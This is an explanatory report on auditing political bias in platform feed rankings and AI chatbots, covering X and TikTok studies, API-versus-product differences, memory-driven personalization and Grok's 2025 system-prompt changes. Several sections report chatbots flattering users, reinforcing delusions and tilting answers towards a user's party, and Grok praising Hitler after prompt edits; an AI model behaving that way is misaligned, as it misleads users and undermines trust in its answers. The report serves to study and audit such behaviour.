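In the largest recent test with scripted accounts, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs on TikTok in New York, Texas and Georgia (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*). Each partisan account watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, then watched TikTok's recommendations for six days. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that matched their side. Accounts trained on Democratic videos received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats.

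Because the auditors controlled what each account watched, differences in real users' habits can't directly explain the gap. Differences in the available videos still could. If Republican creators made more videos, or more popular ones, a ranking that ignored party could produce the same result. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public measures, such as likes, comments and follower counts. The models predicted a much smaller skew than the real one, which makes popularity a less likely explanation. But TikTok can also use signals that outsiders don't see, such as watch time, and the researchers say they can't determine the mechanism.

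Adjusting for engagement can also hide a real bias. If a platform secretly boosts one party's posts, more people see and like them, and the extra likes seem to justify the boost.

The results from scripted accounts also depend on how the auditor sets them up. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, an earlier test on Twitter, the first accounts a bot followed strongly affected its later feed. Bots that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the right, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the center.

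Donated feeds avoid the problem of artificial behavior, but the samples are often small. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) had 51 far-left participants. Among the accounts these users followed, Twitter amplified posts from far-left accounts by 22% (95% interval 5% to 43%). It demoted posts from right-leaning accounts by an estimated 11%, but that interval ran from a 33% demotion to a 12% boost.

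Researchers typically run re-ordering experiments with a browser extension that rearranges posts before the user sees them. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight a feed should give to different values. The resulting feeds fitted the participants' values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. This shows that another ranking is feasible, but it doesn't show that the existing one leans politically.

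### Twitter's own experiment

The best reference feed so far came from Twitter (now X), which kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed when it introduced personalized ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) compared this group with users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter. The study covered posts by 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

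In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gaps were largest in Canada, where the ranked feed increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where it increased Labour's by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

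But when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. Both results can be correct because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose parties A and B each have two politicians, and ranking doubles each politician's reach from 100 users to 200. Party A's politicians used to reach the same 100 users and now reach 200 different users each, so the party's combined reach rises from 100 to 400. Party B's politicians used to reach separate groups of 100 and now reach the same 200 users, so the party's combined reach stays at 200. All four politicians have an amplification of 2, but Party A has an amplification of 4 and Party B has 1. A politician who suspects unfair treatment would look at the individual figure, while someone worried about what voters see would look at the party figure.

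Random assignment made it unlikely that the two groups of users differed to begin with, but the groups weren't fully isolated from each other. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated the effect.

The experiment also did not show why the right did better. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?*, an analysis by CSMaP, a New York University research center, offers one possible explanation. It looked for members of Congress who were often "ratioed", meaning their posts attracted many replies relative to likes or shares, usually a sign of disapproval. In 2021, two Democratic senators who often blocked their own party's measures topped the list, and the next 18 members were all Republicans. If the ranking system counts hostile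 replies as a sign of interest, critics may amplify the politicians they dislike by replying to them.

### A field experiment without X's help

Researchers have since run a similar experiment independently, using the setting that lets X users choose a feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Some also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that the ranked feed had 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts by news organizations than the chronological feed.

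Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users follow accounts they discover through the ranking and continue to see them after it is turned off. Users who switched to the ranked feed ended up with about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not switched.

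The usual measure of amplification can miss much of a ranking's effect if the ranking influences whom people follow. The chronological feed then already contains some of that effect, and dividing by that feed removes it from the result. An auditor could find an amplification of 1 for a party that owes much of its following to the ranking. Twitter's original control group was a better reference in this respect because its members had never had the ranked feed.

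### The 2026 study of values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether X's ranking favors posts that fit users' own values. In September and October 2024, 715 US users installed an extension that collected their ranked "For You" feed and their feed of followed accounts. They also reported their politics and the importance to them of each of 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring. A language model scored the posts for the same values.

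For posts from accounts that a participant followed, the researchers estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of appearing in the ranked feed. They then ranked the values from most to least amplified and calculated the rank correlation with the participants' own ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

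| Correlation with users' own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that the ranking amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | not given | −0.199 | +0.037 |

The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The ranking therefore selected posts that matched those values less closely, especially for Democrats. It amplified posts about obeying rules, security in society and tradition the most, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The overall correlation of −0.150 is weak, but its 95% interval, from −0.169 to −0.132, is well below zero.

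Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of this. Participants liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values (a correlation of −0.070, compared with +0.056 for Republicans). According to X's 2023 documentation, the ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the ranking may learn to show them more of those posts, which leads to more arguments.

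There is much less evidence for this explanation than for the gap. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies if the percentage refers to the 961 value-labeled likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded from 149 participants. The study was also observational, and Epstein told Gault (2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*) that the greater effect on Democrats might instead reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts on X.

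The study found an unequal outcome, but it didn't show that X favors Republicans on purpose. A system that maximizes engagement and has no information about party could produce the same gap. Whether that gap counts as political bias depends on what X claims about its ranking. The result would be evidence against a promise to serve both parties' supporters equally well, but compatible with a promise only to avoid building in a political preference. The study also measured values rather than party support, and its measure of amplification excluded posts from accounts that participants didn't follow.

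Engagement ranking can also fail users by their own judgment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the posts in their engagement-based feed to those in a chronological one. They were less likely to prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the PNAS study's finding was "no longer true", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that in July 2026 the company gave this prediction a 15-fold boost for friends' posts. His statement supports the idea that angry replies affected the feed, but not that they caused the party gap. If they did, repeating the study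 with data from after July 2026 should find a smaller gap. Until someone repeats it, the study is evidence about X in late 2024, and outsiders have only Bier's word that the problem has shrunk.

### The claim that X favors Democrats

Conservative critics have reached the opposite conclusion. Schneider (2025) writes in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* that X boosts Democrats in Congress and demotes Republicans. The Media Research Center (2025), a conservative media watchdog, gave left-leaning news outlets an average "visibility score" of 83 and right-leaning ones 72.

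These scores are based on ratings by Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and don't measure how often anyone saw a post. The organization asked Grok to rate each outlet from 0 to 100 on audience diversity, reputation, toxicity and ability to keep followers, and asked how to weight the four ratings. Media Research Center had used Grok for its scores of members of Congress in 2024, and cited the chatbot's explanation that accounts need a reputation of at least 65 for X to recommend them.

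A chatbot can produce plausible ratings without access to a platform's internal scores. The organization asked Grok three times and averaged the answers, but that doesn't make up for the lack of access. It also reported that Grok relied heavily on left-leaning sources. If so, Grok's high ratings for left-leaning outlets might reflect those sources, and would reveal little about X's feed.

Better data can also support different verdicts. The table uses the shares of posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded in the two feeds before they adjusted for differences between users.

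| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| From liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.44 |
| From conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.41 |

A critic could count posts and report that X showed these users almost twice as much liberal content as conservative content, or measure amplification and report that the ranking favored conservatives. The ranking reduced exposure to liberal news outlets by more percentage points, but exposure to conservative outlets by a slightly larger fraction. Amplification is the better measure of the ranking itself, because the raw shares depend largely on whom the participants followed. By that measure, the evidence from 2023 suggests that the ranking modestly favored conservative posts in general, and the critics' scores give little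 reason to doubt this.

### Tests for hidden suppression

Shadowbanning means reducing the visibility of a user or post without telling the user. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which users most often diagnosed it by noticing a drop in engagement (44%) or checking from a second account (42%).

The check from a second account is the more reliable of the two. An unrelated account searches for the user and looks for their posts and replies where they would normally appear. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) used such checks on Twitter and argues that they produce no false positives, because any account they flag did have reduced visibility at that moment. But the checks detect only known kinds of restriction. A post that drops from third place to three-hundredth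 in the feed can still turn up in a search, so a clean check doesn't rule out demotion.

To detect demotion, auditors usually compare how many views similar accounts get. Ibrahim and Girmay show how easily this comparison can go wrong. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour for most of April 2026. The videos came from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: US immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When they pooled the hourly readings and treated each one as an independent observation, the difference in views per follower between the sides appeared highly significant for Israel and Palestine (*p* < 10^−140) and for Trump. Both differences disappeared when they compared accounts instead.

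As with repeated prompts to a chatbot, the cause was correlated measurements, since a video's view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as at 2 p.m. The design effect was about 180, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay also shuffled the political labels among the accounts at random, which removes any real difference between the sides. The pooled test was still significant 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the test that compared accounts.

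The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their political positions. The typical pro-Palestinian account posted mostly in Arabic and had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, which lowers views per follower. Auditors should match accounts on size, language, subject, format and post age before comparing reach.

The corrected result does not establish equal treatment. For the videos about Trump, the test rules out only a bias that would give a randomly chosen pro-Trump account greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump one more than about 75% of the time, so fairly strong suppression could have gone undetected. Views also depend on how interested the audience is, and matching on public data cannot fully remove that effect.

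A sudden drop in reach can be more informative than a permanent gap, because the account's own past serves as the control. Suppose an account's average views per post fall from 10,000 to 4,000 in a week, while those of 50 similar accounts fall from 10,000 to 8,000. The account now gets half the views that the general trend would predict. The auditor then has to check whether the account changed its subject or posting times that week, or whether a large account stopped sharing its posts.

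Timing alone can mislead auditors about why engagement changed. In a preprint quoted by Werdmuller (2024), Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found a jump in engagement on X in mid-July 2024 and suggested that the platform had changed something. The jump coincided with Musk's endorsement of Trump on July 13, but a gunman shot at Trump the same day, which would have increased engagement with political posts even if the ranking had not changed.

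Twitter made view counts public only in 2022. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) uses them to look for reduced visibility, and notes that the interface researchers once used to collect them is now mostly defunct. Some platforms offer auditors a special interface instead, but its data may differ from what users see.

### X's published code

X has tried to answer such suspicions by publishing its code. The first release came in 2023, and one of its critics told Fortune (2023) that it was "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". The released code relied on machine learning models that it did not define.

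On August 13, 2026, X published far more, including the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You feed, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). X also introduced a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. Slashdot reports that the codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker.

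The tool could quickly show a spam label to a user whose reach has collapsed, giving them something specific to contest. But the absence of a label proves little, because the company decides which restrictions the tool reports. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blog post about the code for handling spam replies, suggests that some demotions may not carry a label that users can see. Another post on the same blog, *Excluded to reduce gameability*, discusses material that X left out of the release.

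Even publishing the complete code would not prove what X runs on its servers. The company could use a different version, or change a setting an hour after publication. Besides the code, the ranking depends on the models' weights and the data they receive.

The release makes a stronger outside test possible. Volunteers could donate their feeds and activity, and auditors could run the published ranker on the same posts and compare its order with the one each volunteer saw. If the orders clearly differ, the auditors lack some of the inputs or X is running a different ranker. If they match across thousands of feeds, the published code probably produced those feeds, though a rule that affects only a few accounts could still go undetected. To rule that out, X would have to prove each ranking decision cryptographically, as some have proposed. Auditors could also set the weight on replies to zero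 and see whether the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrinks, which would test Epstein and colleagues' explanation more directly than their own data could.

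## Whether the tested system is the one users get

X can publish one ranker and run another, and most chatbot audits raise a similar doubt about whether the tested system is the one people use. Auditors usually send prompts through an API, the interface that lets programs query a model, because it is cheap and fast. Most people use an app or website, which adds instructions, tools and memory to the model.

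Providers have used this difference to dismiss unwelcome results. In January 2024, election officials and other experts put voters' questions to five models, including Meta's Llama 2, and all five did poorly, according to AIDP's *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Meta's spokesman replied in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that Llama 2 was "a model for developers". He added that the company's public chatbot, Meta AI, had mostly directed users to official sources when Meta submitted the same prompts. The objection may well have been right, but the only evidence for it was Meta's own test.

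### The layers between a model and its users

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from prompt to answer into nine layers. An outsider can control some of these layers but cannot see others.

| Layer | How the product can differ from the API | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The app may process the text first | Send identical plain text |
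| Account and routing | The provider can treat subscription plans differently or put users in hidden test groups | Use the same plan throughout, but not see the groups |
| User context | The app can draw on memory, custom instructions and earlier chats | Switch these on or off |
| System prompt | The app has hidden instructions, and the API has none by default | Add a circulated copy to the API, which may be incomplete or out of date |
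| Randomness and reasoning settings | The provider chooses them in the app | Vary them in the API only |
| Serving software | The provider may run the app and the API on separate machines | Nothing |
| Model version | The same name may cover different versions | Match the names, but not verify the version |
| Tools | The app may search the web unasked | Usually switch them off |
| Output | The app adds formatting and possibly filters | Strip the formatting, but not see the filters |

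The system prompt is an obvious place for political rules. In 2024, OpenAI told The Free Press that it had instructed ChatGPT not to express preferences about candidates or issues, even when users ask for them. If that instruction was in ChatGPT's system prompt, an auditor who used the API without it would have tested a different system from the one ChatGPT users got.

An API test can still be the right one for some buyers. A government agency that builds an assistant on the API should test the API with its own system prompt and search tool. It would learn fairly little from testing the consumer app.

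### Stanford's comparison of APIs and products

Wang and colleagues at Stanford measured the combined effect of these layers between March and May 2026. They tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks. Six benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three cover social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They asked each system every question five times through the API and five times through the website.

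To remove every difference they could, the researchers created new accounts with the same plan and settings for each provider, started each trial in a clean browser profile, and turned off memory and chat history. They also disabled web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. A program waited until every session was ready, then sent the prompts within seconds of one another, so an update between the two tests could hardly explain a difference. The same software scored both sets of answers.

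Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap was about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The seven systems also ranked differently on the API and the website. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.52 across the benchmarks and was weakest where the systems' scores were close together.

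Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites. Mismatches were therefore about two thirds more common on the websites (5.2% compared with 3.1%). An auditor who uses API data to decide how many runs a website audit needs may plan too few.

Each item in the social-bias benchmark is a short story about people from different groups, followed by a question that invites a stereotype. One of the three possible answers is that the story gives too little information. The average score was 93.3% through the API and 91.1% on the websites. The table also includes a third condition, in which the researchers gave the API a publicly circulated copy of the product's system prompt, where one existed.

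| System | API | API with circulated system prompt | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | not tested | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% | not tested | 91.3% |

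Six systems did worse on the website than through the API, but GPT 5.3 Instant did better. An auditor comparing OpenAI's two models would have judged GPT 5.4 less biased than GPT 5.3 through the API but more biased in ChatGPT. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because a system also loses points for answering that there is too little information when the story settles the question.

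The gap was much larger for sycophancy. The researchers used 100 pairs of posts about personal disputes, with the poster right in one version and wrong in the other. Through the API, the systems avoided siding with the poster both times in 79% of pairs, compared with 67% on the websites. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure fell from 73% to 44%. This matters for political audits because a chatbot that sides with whoever is asking may also do so when users reveal their political party.

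### The attempt to reproduce the products

Adding settings to the API did not reproduce the products, so auditors cannot rely on the more convenient API to test them. The circulated system prompts did bring the API's consistency closer to that of the websites. For the five systems with such prompts, they lowered agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, which is not significantly different from the websites' 94.8%.

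Adding the circulated prompts to API requests did not reliably eliminate the difference in accuracy between the API and the website, which remained significant in 22 of 45 comparisons. On the social-bias benchmark, the average distance from the website score shrank from about 2.5 points to 1.4. On other tests, the prompts sometimes moved API scores much further from the website scores. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88% on a sentence-completion test through the API and 91% in ChatGPT, but only 63% through the API with the circulated prompt. On the sycophancy test, the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's API score from 79% to 88%, further from its website score of 68%.

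The other settings had even less effect. Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of word choice for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight combinations. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight.

The cause of the gap remains unknown. Different accounts gave similar results in a separate check, but the researchers could not confirm that the website and the API ran the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from differences between versions. The average gap of 3.4 points is also probably a poor estimate for ordinary users, because the ChatGPT accounts were on an Enterprise plan and the researchers had switched off memory and search. Those features are among the most likely to make a product differ from its API.

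None of the nine benchmarks compares political sides, so the study doesn't show how well a political audit's results would transfer to the product. A paired test partly protects against differences between the tested system and the product. If the product refuses an extra 3% of requests of every kind, the difference between left-leaning and right-leaning requests stays the same. That protection fails if the product has a filter for election topics or an instruction about one politician.

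### Longer conversations

API tests also gave an inaccurate picture of ChatGPT in an earlier study of whole conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Another model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as pushing back.

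GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, where it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed slightly more harmful behavior in ChatGPT than through the API, so no fixed correction to the API results would have worked for both models. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also looked larger through the API, where GPT-4o showed roughly six or more times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, compared with about three times as much in ChatGPT.

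OpenAI presented these API versions in its documentation as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so researchers picking the wrong model does not fully explain the mismatch. One possible cause is that ChatGPT can pass sensitive conversations to a different model that reasons for longer, which Kirgis and colleagues say nobody can test at scale through the API. With only 14 conversations for each model and route, the exact ratios are uncertain. The graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held with each grader.

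### Princeton's test of memory

Both studies left out memory, which lets a chatbot use what it has learned about a user from earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested the effect of memory in the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

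The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, saw the four answers together in random order and rated their slant. GPT-6.1 comes from the company that makes ChatGPT, but a general leniency towards ChatGPT would affect all four answers and largely cancel out when comparing memory on with memory off.

The repeated runs are necessary because ChatGPT varies its answers anyway. Suppose that two answers to the same question, with the same settings, typically differ by half a point on the judges' scale. An auditor who asks once with memory on and once with memory off will find an average gap of half a point even if memory does nothing. More participants will not help, because the size of a gap is never negative and random gaps cannot cancel out. The project therefore subtracted the random part:

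memory effect = average gap between answers with different settings − average gap between answers with the same setting

If answers differ by 0.6 points across settings and by 0.5 points within the same setting, the memory effect is 0.1 points. The project found that turning memory on added 0.12 standard deviations to the gap, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was largest for questions about news.

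This measures how much memory changes the slant, but not in which direction. To measure direction, the project compared each participant's answers with memory on and off, counted movement towards the participant's own party as positive, and averaged the results, which tends to cancel out random differences. The memory-off answers are needed because participants in different states ask about different candidates. Comparing a Michigan Democrat's answers directly with an Ohio Republican's would mix the effect of the user with that of the question. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001).

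An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that most answers move slightly or that one in thirty moves by 3 points. In one of the project's examples, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer had the strongest possible Democratic slant and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Both came with memory on, but that would happen about one time in four if memory made no difference.

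The slant seems to have come mainly from what the answers emphasized. In a post that Nieman Lab quoted, the project reported no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The project's results are preliminary and may change. It covered one chatbot and people willing to install an extension, who could hide parts of the answers before sharing them. The judges could sometimes have guessed which answers used memory, such as when an answer mentioned the user's job. The comparison may also understate overall personalization, because even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data. MIT researchers who are studying how election answers vary between users on several chatbots told Hsu that it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias (*Voters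 Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### Whether tailoring counts as bias

If a model's answers shift left for Democrats and right for Republicans by the same amount, the provider favors neither party. An audit with new accounts would miss this shift because those accounts have no history. A study of real accounts would also miss it if it pooled both parties' users.

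Whether this is bias depends on the claim being tested. It is compatible with a promise not to favor any party, but it counts against a promise that users with different politics get equivalent answers. Even for the second promise, the auditor needs a tolerance to decide whether 0.1 points is a breach.

Some tailoring is useful. A nurse who asks about a Senate race may want to hear more about the candidates' health policies, and a chatbot that knows the user's job can save them a follow-up question. The answer the nurse gets may lean towards one party simply because that party says more about hospitals. A defender of personalization could add that people have always chosen newspapers that suit them.

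Newspaper readers know roughly what they have chosen, but a ChatGPT user sees only one version of an answer and may not realize that an old conversation affected it. The US procurement rules similarly make exceptions for slant that the user asked for or can readily see. Slant based on what the model inferred from last month's chats is usually neither requested nor easy to see.

Auditors can partly separate useful tailoring from political pandering. They could set up two accounts whose histories show the same job and interest in drug prices but support for different parties, then ask both to assess the same candidate's drug policy. If the assessments differ systematically, relevance to the user is a poor explanation. They could then vary the job and keep the party the same. A change in which policies the answer covers would be much easier to defend than a change in how favorably it describes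 them.

### Choosing what to cover

The auditor should first identify which users the claim covers and how they reach the system. People usually reach a public chatbot through its app or website with the default settings, including web search. New accounts are easy to compare, but they represent only new users. Accounts with invented histories let the auditor control what the chatbot remembers, though the histories may be unrealistic. Volunteers' accounts are the most realistic, but they are the hardest to obtain and raise privacy problems.

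Place and language need the same attention. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a useful example, tested the default consumer models of six developers on questions about US elections, with some prompts written for particular states, and compared answers in English and Spanish. It collected 2,400 responses, 400 per model.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Three subscription plans, memory on or off, search on or off, two languages and five places make 120 combinations. Under the earlier assumptions, the auditor needs about 10,400 queries per combination to certify equal refusal rates within 2 points, or 1.25 million for all of them. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the providers or triggering their bot defenses. At that rate, the audit would take nearly three years. Providers' terms of service may also forbid automated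 use of their websites.

Auditors can run fewer tests by assigning each prompt a random combination of settings. They can then estimate the average effect of each setting from the whole sample, and test the most common combinations and any suspicious ones more thoroughly. This method can still miss a bias that appears only under a particular combination, such as Spanish with memory on.

The auditor can also run the main test through the API, send a random subset of the prompts through the product, and use the average difference on that subset to correct the API results. With 500 pairs of prompts, if the two routes give different results on 12% of them, the correction has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large mismatch but not to certify that the product and the API differ by less than 2 points. Each model needs its own correction,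 since the product versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed from their API versions in opposite directions.

### Wording a finding for only some settings

A clean result supports a claim only about the settings tested, or about a wider group from which the auditor drew them at random. "The chatbot is politically neutral" is therefore too broad for almost any audit. A defensible version, for an imaginary audit, might read:

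"From March 1 to 14, 2027, the free web app refused left-leaning and right-leaning requests on 300 listed US policy disputes at rates within 2 percentage points of each other (95% confidence). We tested in English, using new accounts in Ohio and Texas with search on and memory off. We did not test paid plans, other languages or accounts with a history."

If the auditor used the API, the finding should name the API model and the system prompt, and refer to the consumer product only if the auditor also tested a sample there. When results differ between settings, the auditor should report them separately. Suppose the refusal gap is zero in English and 8 points in Spanish, and 90% of users write in English and the other 10% in Spanish. The average gap, weighted by usage, is 0.8 points, which is within the tolerance, but Spanish-speaking users need to know that the gap in their language is 8 points.

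## Detecting that the model behind an interface has changed

Even a finding worded this carefully describes the system only as it was from March 1 to 14. On March 15 the provider could retrain the model, edit the system prompt or adjust a filter, and providers often make such changes without telling anyone. Many APIs have version names that suggest a fixed model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that regulators assess a system once and then assume that the API keeps serving the same model, although users have no practical way to check.

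Auditors can regularly test whether the model has changed and repeat the full audit only if it has. This takes far fewer queries than repeating the whole audit every week, which would also solve the problem. Under the earlier assumptions, certifying equal refusal rates takes about 10,400 queries each time, while some methods of detecting a change need as few as 15 very short queries per check.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

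In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read the prompt, and according to a report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, the instruction also appeared in the model's visible reasoning. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking and that the company removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*).

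For a few hours on May 14, Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, tighten its review of changes and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

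Both changes were noticeable without statistics, because one was in a readable prompt and the other produced absurd replies. A gradual shift in political answers is harder to see. The New York Times measured one by asking Grok 41 political questions through the API with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied under the May 16 prompt that it could not answer without "neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, which asked for "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left.

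By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right and its answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the Times's summary in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An audit from mid-May would have been badly out of date by then.

xAI's published prompts made the Times's comparison possible, but they are an incomplete record. On July 7, a code update brought back old instructions for 16 hours, as xAI explained in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During this episode, Grok praised Hitler. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that a line xAI blamed for the episode was missing from the published history, which the company updated by hand.

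A provider can also change a model's answers without changing the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was the same. Further training is one possible reason.

The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses runs without these political instructions, and it gave more neutral answers to the Times's questions. An auditor monitoring only that version would probably have missed all the prompt changes on X.

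### Model equality testing

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can run a reference copy and check whether a company's API serves the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the reference copy and the live service, and collect several answers to each prompt from both.
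2. For every two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same character. This count is the string kernel, the test's measure of similarity.
3. Compute the distance between the two sets of answers, known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the live set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

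4. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times.

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 20 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match at 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be close to 20 and the distance close to zero. The shuffles show how large a distance chance alone produces. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.8%, and the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the models are the same.

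Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models from the Llama and Mistral families. They asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They then altered the models by watermarking the text (adding a hidden statistical pattern) or quantizing the weights (storing them less precisely to reduce computation). At the 5% significance level, the test's median power to detect these changes was 77.4%.

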